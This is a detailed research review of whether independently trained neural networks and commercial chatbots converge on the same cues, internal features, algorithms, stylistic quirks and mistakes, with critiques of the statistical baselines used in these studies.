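A network trained on X-rays and one trained to compare sentences can't rely on the same cue, but they may both tend to use whichever predictive cue is easiest to extract. Experiments with planted cues give good evidence of this tendency. They can't show which cues matter in ordinary data, where several are predictive at once. To find that out, an experimenter has to remove a natural cue or make it uninformative, as Stojnić and colleagues did when they assigned compression settings at random.

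Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, tested competition between cues directly by training image classifiers on nine broad ImageNet classes with informative backgrounds, informative watermarks or both. They tested the classifiers on pictures with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Those trained with only informative backgrounds did worst, those trained with only informative watermarks did best, and those trained with both fell in between. A second cue seems to have reduced reliance on the first. All the classifiers tended to rely on such cues, but how badly they failed depended on which cues the training pictures contained.

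If networks have this tendency, removing one cue might make them rely more on another. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study of image classifiers that found this. By contrast, Stojnić and colleagues found that training an encoder to hide compression also reduced its sensitivity to cameras and resizing. Both results could hold if compression and camera traces depend on the same fine detail in the pixels, while a background and a watermark have little in common. Removing a cue would then weaken other cues that the network extracts in the same way, but the network could still rely on cues it extracts differently.

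## Comparisons of features and circuits inside networks

Similar errors don't prove that two networks use similar methods, so researchers have to look inside the networks to check. The results are clearest for networks small enough to understand completely.

### One task, two algorithms

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. On a clock with p hours, small transformers learn to place each number a on a circle at the angle

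θ(a) = 2πka / p,

where k is a whole number that can differ between networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that networks use such circles in at least two ways. Some networks add the two angles, which gives each possible answer c the score

cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c)).

This is highest for the correct answer. Other networks average the two points on the circle and work out the answer from the direction of the average, which gives the score

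|cos((θ(a) − θ(b)) / 2)| × cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, this distance is close to zero and so are all the scores, so the network needs further circles with other values of k. Both kinds of network can answer every question correctly, so an experimenter has to distinguish them by checking whether the scores depend on the distance between a and b. Small changes to the training settings or initial weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several in parallel.

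In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a wider family of tasks that includes modular addition. They concluded that their networks all used one general method, but that the components, such as the values of k, varied from run to run. Researchers call agreement on the general method weak universality, while strong universality would also require the same components.

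### Why the weights themselves do not match

Nobody can yet write out the algorithm of a large language model in this way. Comparing the weights directly doesn't help either, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their biases and all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, and ten neurons can be put in 3,628,800 different orders. For a ReLU neuron, doubling the bias and incoming weights and halving the outgoing weights doesn't change the output either.

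Another reason is rotation. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Suppose h is this list and a layer reads it through the weights W. If Q is a rotation and Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, then

(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh.

If h is the residual stream vector, W is a weight matrix that reads it, and Q is a rotation, a second network could store Qh instead of h, use WQᵀ instead of W, and compute the same result, provided its layers also write their output in the rotated coordinates. Transformers rescale the residual stream before reading it, but a common form of rescaling depends only on the length of h, which rotation preserves.

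Mixing individual neurons would change their behavior, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own input. Researchers can therefore compare neurons across networks by finding the right pairs, but they have to align the coordinates of residual streams before comparing them.

### Neurons and attention heads

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds by correlating the activations of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

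Neurons without a match in the other model may be specific to their run, or the two models may represent the same information in different combinations of neurons. A useful control is to replace one model's neurons with random mixtures of them. If the mixtures match the other model's neurons as well as the original neurons do, the individual neuron is the wrong unit for the comparison.

Attention patterns are easier to compare, because they show how much each token attends to each earlier one and don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used them in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* to compare repeated runs of 26 architectures. They trained 50 runs of each model with two, four or eight layers, and five runs of each 12-layer model. For every head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar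 attention pattern, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns.

Attention heads in the middle layers varied most between training runs. In one eight-layer model, average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, and deeper models diverged more in the middle. In the later layers, the heads that varied most between runs tended to affect the model's output more than others in their layer. Training with weight decay made the heads considerably more similar across runs. The residual stream varied much less than the heads, so different runs may distribute similar computations differently among their heads.

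Some of these cosines may overstate how similar the heads are. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even unrelated heads have a cosine above 0. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to, while another always attends to the first token, as in a pure attention sink. Their cosine is 0.68 on a prompt of five tokens and 0.30 on a prompt of 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens, and part of that fall could come from the measure itself.

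A suitable baseline for judging how well an attention head matches across runs is its similarity to the other heads in its own layer and run. By that comparison, the early and late layers are highly stable partly because the heads within each layer are alike, which makes a good match easy to find. Heads in the middle layers were the least similar to others in their layer.

Researchers can also compare attention heads by what they do. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched two Pythia models for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". Disabling these heads made the models worse at distinguishing the senses. But in the smaller model, the heads' attention depended heavily on the position and part of speech of the disambiguating word. Before counting how many runs contain a "word-sense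 head", researchers should test whether the head still attends to the disambiguating word when the sentence changes.

### Two autoencoders trained on one network

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for more meaningful units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of features. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up one direction for each active feature. The TopK version keeps only the k most active features. With 16,384 features and k = 64, for example, it rebuilds each activation vector from at most 64 directions.

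If two models seem to contain different features, the models may differ, or the autoencoders may have described the same activity differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested the second possibility alone by training two autoencoders on the same layer of one model, Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different initial weights. They paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

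Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same network from different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. With a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features appeared in just one. Many unmatched features still had clear explanations, so a feature that makes sense to a person won't necessarily appear in another autoencoder.

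Other studies report different shares of matching features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between two seeds. The studies match features in different ways, but Paulo and Belrose tried two matching methods and got nearly the same result from each, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

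The amount of training data may explain more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activity with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity well even with 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee repeatable features.

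#### Different axes for the same space

Most features in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features, which rarely reappeared, more often responded to fragments of words. Disabling them did little harm to the model's predictions, and less than disabling stable features did, even though Gerasimov and colleagues disabled four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those are active.

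Together, however, the unstable features' directions covered much the same part of the space in every run, so the features were not pure noise. Similarly, two people can describe every point on a flat sheet of paper with different pairs of axes, and neither pair is more correct. If the model's activity fills a region without being concentrated along particular directions, each autoencoder has to learn its own axes. This may also explain why *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found nearly identical overall results with autoencoders whose individual features differed.

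*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) seems at first to contradict the GPT-2 result. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The cause is a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in many models' activity. It comes from extremely large values connected with attention sinks. Suppose this direction is (1, 0). An autoencoder can produce it with one feature:

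1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0).

It can also use two features whose vertical parts cancel:

0.83 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.83 × (0.6, −0.8) ≈ (1, 0).

TopK training does not favour either solution as long as the number of active features stays within the limit, so different runs find different combinations. Removing one feature of a pair does great harm because the other's vertical part no longer cancels. These features dominate a list of the top 50, but they make up only about 1% of the total, so they have little effect on averages over thousands of features.

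The explanation also implies that a penalty on total strength should make runs agree more by favouring the single feature, which needs a total strength of 1, over the pair above, which needs 1.67. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that matched rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. This fits an earlier finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders with a similar penalty agreed more across seeds. But a penalty could lead every run to the same axes even if the model doesn't use them, so repeatability alone doesn't show which features are real.

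### Whether two networks contain the same features

Networks trained from different seeds have long seemed to represent similar information in different coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reviews studies from 2017 and 2018 that found this. McCann (2026) makes the stronger claim in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that the coordinates of separately trained transformers differ by essentially a random rotation. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its largest model has 71 million parameters.

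McCann trained an autoencoder on each of nine runs of Pythia-70m and compared the decoder directions. The runs looked almost identical by this measure. In the middle layers, about 98% or more of the features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. But when McCann used the autoencoder from one run to reconstruct the activity of another, the explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the layers. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average, so in many cases the autoencoder did worse than predicting the average.

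Next, McCann fitted a rotation between each pair of runs. The fitted rotation R minimises the total squared difference between AR and B, where A and B are the activity of the two runs on the same text. After rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

#### Problems with the two headline figures

If the rotations are random, the 98% figure needs another explanation. A random rotation in 512 dimensions leaves almost any direction nearly perpendicular to where it started. Even the closest of 4,096 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given direction. Features that recur up to a random rotation should therefore not match before anyone corrects for the rotation.

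One possibility is that the autoencoders all started from the same random weights and then changed little. They trained on only about 65,000 tokens (256 passages of 256 tokens each), and McCann does not say whether they shared a starting seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, that every autoencoder in it had started from the same seed. They suspect that this produced the matches another group had found between features in neighbouring layers. Starting every autoencoder from different weights would control for this.

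The recovery of explained variance is also weaker evidence than it seems. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 93% to 96% of the variance in the middle layers of three larger Pythia models. If Pythia-70m is similar, a rotation that aligned only this direction could bring explained variance to about 0.95. In one of their examples, an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Repeating McCann's test with the main direction removed would be a much stricter comparison.

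McCann also ran a control using autoencoders from a toy transformer that checks brackets. They could reconstruct random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, provided the noise had the same average and correlations as real activity. A high score therefore doesn't show that the noise, or another model, contains the same features.

Comparing how strongly each feature responds to particular tokens is more informative. Between two runs of Pythia-70m, the average correlation of these responses was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. The runs therefore share some structure that their different coordinates had hidden, but they fall well short of having a full set of matching features.

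#### Independent tests

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests whether a rotation is enough to transfer a steering vector from one model to another. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its output. Across language models, vision transformers and an image generator, a fitted rotation achieved 81% to 92% of the effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew. But even the best linear map sometimes achieved only part of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and the paper describes the agreement between models as approximate.

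Models of different sizes have residual streams of different widths, so researchers need a more general linear map to connect them. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the activity of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, once mapped to the 160-million-parameter version, worked about as well as one trained directly on the larger model. Vectors that made one Gemma model answer in a particular language transferred well to a larger Gemma model for some languages and poorly for others.

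*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single set of features for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The shared set explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders did. When features were selected separately for each model, their strengths correlated 1.8 times as well between models as those of separately trained autoencoders whose features were matched afterwards.

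But the training rewarded each model's features for rebuilding the activity of the others, so some of this agreement comes from the method. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only that a shared set of features can be learned for these models. A useful control would be to include an untrained model among the four. If its features aligned just as well, we could infer little from the alignment about what the trained models had learned.

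### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If separate runs agree up to a rotation, models with different data and architectures might do so too. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models become more capable, they converge on a common representation of the world, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Much of the evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. Researchers take a set of captioned pictures and find the ten that a vision model represents as most similar to a given picture, then find the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption. If three of the ten captions belong to pictures on the first list, the overlap is 0.3. With 1,000 captioned pictures, chance would give about 0.01.

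Critics argue that other measures of similarity have much higher chance levels. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two reasons. Scores can rise with the width of the models even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which favours deep models. If the scores were independent random draws, the best of the 36 comparisons between two six-layer models would be about two standard deviations above the average, while the best of the 576 between two 24-layer models would be about three above.

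*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses a control that shuffles which items belong together, repeats the whole calculation, and compares the real score with the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the evidence that larger models agree on the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the agreement on nearest neighbours remained. According to the paper's summary, models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

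Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that the correction can remove the trend in overall similarity because it applies to the best score over all layers. The trend's disappearance therefore may not mean that the models fail to converge, and they consider the question of overall convergence open. They also point out that the agreement proposed in the original hypothesis is much stronger than its evidence from neighbours could establish.

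The dispute matters for the rotation claim. If two models placed all items at the same distances from one another, they would differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If they agree only on which items are neighbours, no rotation can fully align them, although one may still align them partly. Rotations have had partial success in carrying steering vectors between models, which suggests that the models tested fall somewhere between these two cases.

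### Preferences present before training

Some differences between networks exist before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained transformers 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model gave the highest probability of coming next. If a model were unbiased, each token in its vocabulary of about 50,000 should rank first about 0.002% of the time.

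In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token ranked first in 4.0% to 6.4% of cases with one seed, depending on sequence length. With another seed, a different token ranked first in 5.2% to 10.2% of cases. The embeddings and output layer were the same in both, so this strong bias towards one token came from the random weights between them. The effect was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, where the token that most often ranked first did so in only 0.06% to 0.09% of cases and changed with input length.

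Li and colleagues trace the effect to the activation function and attention. The activation function in many GPT-style models treats positive and negative inputs differently, so its average output isn't zero. This pushes all tokens in a common direction that depends on the random weights. Attention then averages the tokens, which preserves what they have in common and cancels much of the rest. By the last layer, very different inputs have similar representations and often lead to the same next token. Models with this type of architecture are therefore systematically biased towards one token, which varies with the seed.

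They also report that these preferences persist through training. Their method, SeedPrint, uses the preferences to distinguish models that differ only in their initial weights, even after extensive training on different kinds of data. This can be consistent with the finding by Chang and colleagues that language models with the same seed were only slightly more alike in the harmful requests they failed to refuse. A trace that a statistical test can detect on random tokens may be too weak to affect how a model answers a normal question.

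The best control for a method like SeedPrint would be to train models with every combination of several sets of initial weights and several data orders. If the preferences come from the initial weights, SeedPrint should group the models by those weights regardless of data order. The test should also include many unrelated models, to measure how often SeedPrint reports a family connection that doesn't exist.

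### Similarities that come from the tool

A tool for looking inside networks can produce similar results for every network, including one that has learned nothing. The best-known case is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recalculated the maps. With some methods, the maps barely changed and still outlined the object, because they depended more on the edges in the picture than on what the network had learned.

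If one of those methods gives similar maps for ten separately trained classifiers, this may not show that all ten use the same part of the picture, because the method might give the same maps for ten random networks. A researcher can control for this by repeating the comparison with randomised weights and counting only the similarity above the level found there.

According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) raised a similar problem for autoencoders, which can yield features with plausible automatic explanations even when trained on transformers with random weights. One likely reason is that even an untrained transformer gives each token its own vector, so a feature can respond to a particular word or word fragment although the model has learned nothing about it. Two trained models may therefore share a feature for the word "often" simply because both received text containing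 it. Researchers should check whether a recurring feature also appears in untrained models with the same architecture and tokens.

That control tests the model, but testing the autoencoder requires a different one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or decoder keeps its random initial values, or stays close to them. Full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons on Gemma and Llama models. It was significantly better at identifying a concept from a single feature in only 21 of them, and at changing a specific part of the model's behaviour in only 20. With only three seeds per condition, some real differences may have gone undetected. Still, where random directions work nearly as well as trained ones, success at these tasks can't show that the autoencoder has found the features the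 model uses.

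## Similar quirks in chatbots from different developers

Outside researchers can't repeat the training of a commercial chatbot, so they can only send prompts to the released models and compare the replies. This shows whether a quirk occurs in the systems people use, and it covers more developers, designs and sizes than any research group could train itself. But researchers can hold almost nothing about the models constant. Itzhak and colleagues could swap the instruction data of two models, whereas most companies don't disclose their pretraining data, their post-training or whether one model descends from another.

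Undisclosed ancestry can seriously distort comparisons between chatbots from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. Two of them, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two. They may be the same model, in which case their matching errors are not evidence that independent models develop the same misconceptions.

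### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers to write stories. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave each model five short prompts, such as "Tell me a story", and ran each prompt 1,000 times, which produced 20,000 stories in total.

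A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a keeper in 48.1%. The name Elias appeared in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno used another language model to extract the names, places and professions. They kept words that at least half the models used, then picked out the most common ones with a statistical procedure. This left 11 words: the three names, "lighthouse", "keeper" and six other professions, such as "clockmaker" and "librarian". At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Since the researchers chose the words for being common in these stories, we should expect them to be rarer elsewhere, but that can hardly explain why "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in published novels.

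### Why word frequency does not explain the stories

The simplest explanation would be that the models repeat whatever is common in their training data. Hamilton and Mimno checked 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, then amateur stories from Reddit, which had similar rates. They also examined OLMo 3, whose training data are public. The table gives uses per million words for six of the 11 words.

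| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

The names were most common in the post-training stories, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories (3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. A model that matched this rate would use one of the words about 4% of the time, not 88%.

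The words' frequency rankings don't match either. "Elara" was five times as common as "Mara" in the post-training stories, but less than a quarter as common in the generated ones. "Mayor" was also more common than "Mara" in the post-training stories, yet the models rarely used it. However, the figures for generated stories combine all four models, while the training data are only OLMo's, so the exact ratios may not hold for any single model.

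What users ask for may explain part of the gap. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games or cartoons, where the user has presumably already chosen the characters. "Write a story" leaves that choice to the model, so the more relevant figure is how often the 11 words appear in replies to open requests. Hamilton and Mimno don't report that figure, but it could be well above 4%, since they found that the lighthouse stories were concentrated in generic fiction. However, they also say that more complex prompts led to similar behaviour.

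#### WildChat and the preference data

Most of the examples, 1,803 of the 3,053, come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and datasets derived from it. Some press coverage has blamed WildChat, but these datasets also supply about three quarters of all the post-training stories. Only 2.6% of their stories contain one of the words, according to the paper's table (3.0% using the count of 1,803). The rate is higher in the data for the later stages of post-training.

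| Stage of OLMo 3's post-training | Stories | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on sample answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It therefore tends to make a word more likely only if the word is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred answers. Elias may appear just as often in the rejected stories, in which case DPO would do little to make the name more likely, so the 8.0% doesn't show that DPO caused the quirk.

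Preference training could nevertheless turn a rare kind of story into the usual one. In its standard mathematical form, the model tries to earn a high reward but pays a penalty, with strength β, for departing from its earlier behaviour. If stories of one kind all earn A more reward than the others, the best solution is

new odds = old odds × e^(A/β).

Going from 3.9% to 88.3% multiplies the odds by about 188, so A/β would have to be about 5.2. With β = 0.1, an advantage of about half a unit of reward would be enough. A small but consistent preference can therefore have a large effect, although nobody has shown that this happened with the lighthouse stories.

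Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training might favour such stories because many of the others contain copyrighted characters or adult content, which models may learn to avoid by choosing the safest stories they have seen. They leave this conjecture to future work. It could explain why the models prefer harmless stories, but not why they choose a lighthouse over other harmless settings. Since OLMo's data are public, somebody could test the idea by repeating its post-training once without the unsafe stories and once without the lighthouse stories.

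It is also unclear why four developers' models share the quirk. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models probably learned from the same preference data, but three of the four developers don't publish theirs. The models may instead have learned the words from one another's stories. "Elara" is almost absent from the novels and web fiction but common in the post-training stories, many of which came from ChatGPT.

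### Invented experts

Other invented names differ between developers. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Claude, ten versions of GPT and one Gemini model to invent experts, researchers and protagonists. They used 30 prompts each for a single person, a pair and a trio.

Claude most often named its expert Elena Vasquez, and often paired her with Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93% of its replies to the single-person prompts, and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of its replies to the pair prompts. GPT models favoured Elara Voss, who appeared in up to 23% of replies and had no regular partner. The three families evidently had different default names.

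The names also changed between releases. The table lists the Claude models in order of release.

| Claude model | Elena Vasquez (single-person prompts) | Vasquez and Chen together (pair prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
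| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

The pair became rarer, while the frequency of Vasquez alone fell sharply, recovered and fell again. Brzozowski and Chung believe that Anthropic actively suppressed the names. The replies can't confirm this, because a change in the training data could have had the same effect.

With 30 prompts, 23% is only seven replies, and 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The drop from seven replies to none is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), but chance could easily explain the differences between 10%, 3% and 0%.

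Vasquez and Chen appeared together in 26 of the 270 replies. If each model had used the two names independently, at the rates it showed on the pair prompts, they would have appeared together in about 13. This suggests that the names are linked and not just common individually, although some prompts may suit both.

### Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' whole replies to 100 open-ended requests adapted from real conversations. Their main results cover 25 models, each answering every request 50 times. They used an embedding model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between replies.

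For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between replies from the same model was above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "with bold, eye-catching". When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most replies compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

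#### A stricter null

Interpreting these similarities requires a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired replies. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such pairs usually answer unrelated prompts. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their similarity will easily exceed this level. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* likewise describes the figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

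Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They took the replies from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. They identified different ideas by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by asking a language model to label the text.

| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
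|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.703 | 20% |

Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of their same-prompt pairs were above 0.8. This is 1.9 times the share for different ideas under clustering and 3.1 times the share under labelling, so the stricter null removes much of the effect but not all.

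However, the 61.2% comes from pairs of replies by the same model, generated with min-p sampling, which should make replies more varied. The remaining effect is therefore about how much a model repeats itself, not how much different developers' models agree. The lowest averages between different models, about 0.71, are close to the medians for different ideas, so some pairs of models may have little in common beyond the prompt.

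The stricter null excludes every pair of replies that share an idea. Independent writers sometimes choose the same idea, so excluding these pairs makes the null lower than the similarity we should expect from independent writers. But the replies all come from chatbots, and a common chatbot style could make even replies with different ideas look similar, which would raise the null.

#### Counting ideas

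In another test, instead of using embeddings, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 replies from the 43 models, and in 80.5% of 750 replies from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The weaver and related images appeared in only 3.3% and 13.6%, respectively. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the replies form one dominant group and many small ones, rather than the two main groups Jiang and colleagues described.

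This corrects the description, but the models still agree substantially. Two replies drawn at random from the 43 models would both mention a river in about 81% of cases. Time is a favourable example because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The river is also an ancient metaphor for time, so people might choose it nearly as often.

The agreement also depends on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose, the most common idea accounted for about 35% of the replies they could classify, down from 48%. However, the researchers could classify fewer of these replies, and the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

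#### Comparing models with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides the human comparison that the earlier studies lacked. The study covers replies from 23 open-weight models to 390 prompts in 13 languages, along with about three human answers per prompt, which volunteers had written for an existing dataset.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
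|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages, and less alike in Basque. The 0.093 difference between models and people is much smaller than the gap between same-prompt replies and unrelated pairs, but it suggests that shared prompts don't explain all the agreement between models.

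Length is a possible confounder because the models' answers were about four times as long as people's. When Davey and colleagues cut all the answers to 500 characters, the result for repeated answers from one model hardly changed. They ran that check only on single models, so length may still explain part of the 0.093. The models also came from only five families, and models in the same family may share data or be built from the same earlier models.

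### The same wrong answers

Questions with known answers let researchers compare models' mistakes. Kim and colleagues used results from two public leaderboards to calculate how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

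On the Hugging Face leaderboard, after adjusting for other factors, models agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different developers and architectures.

The last column assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose instead that models choose independently, but one of three wrong options attracts 75% of them and the others attract 15% and 10%. Two models that are both wrong will then agree with probability

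0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595,

which is almost the 60% found on HELM. Tempting options might also explain why stronger models agree more. If they answer the straightforward questions correctly, most of their remaining errors may be on questions with a particularly misleading option.

Shared errors have practical consequences whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

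Goel and colleagues developed a more detailed measure, CAPA, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Like error consistency, it corrects for the models' accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and considers the probability a model gives to each option. According to Kim and colleagues, this study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

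#### Question difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both kinds of measurement. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. The new analysis adds question difficulty to the null, using a model from educational testing:

probability that model j is right on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly ability matters for that item, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Each item is one answer option of one question, so the null also allows some wrong options to be more tempting than others. When the null included difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank considerably, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

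This isn't conclusive, because the analysis estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. Ten identical copies of one model would all get a given question right or all get it wrong, so the analysis would classify every question as very easy or very hard and find no excess agreement.

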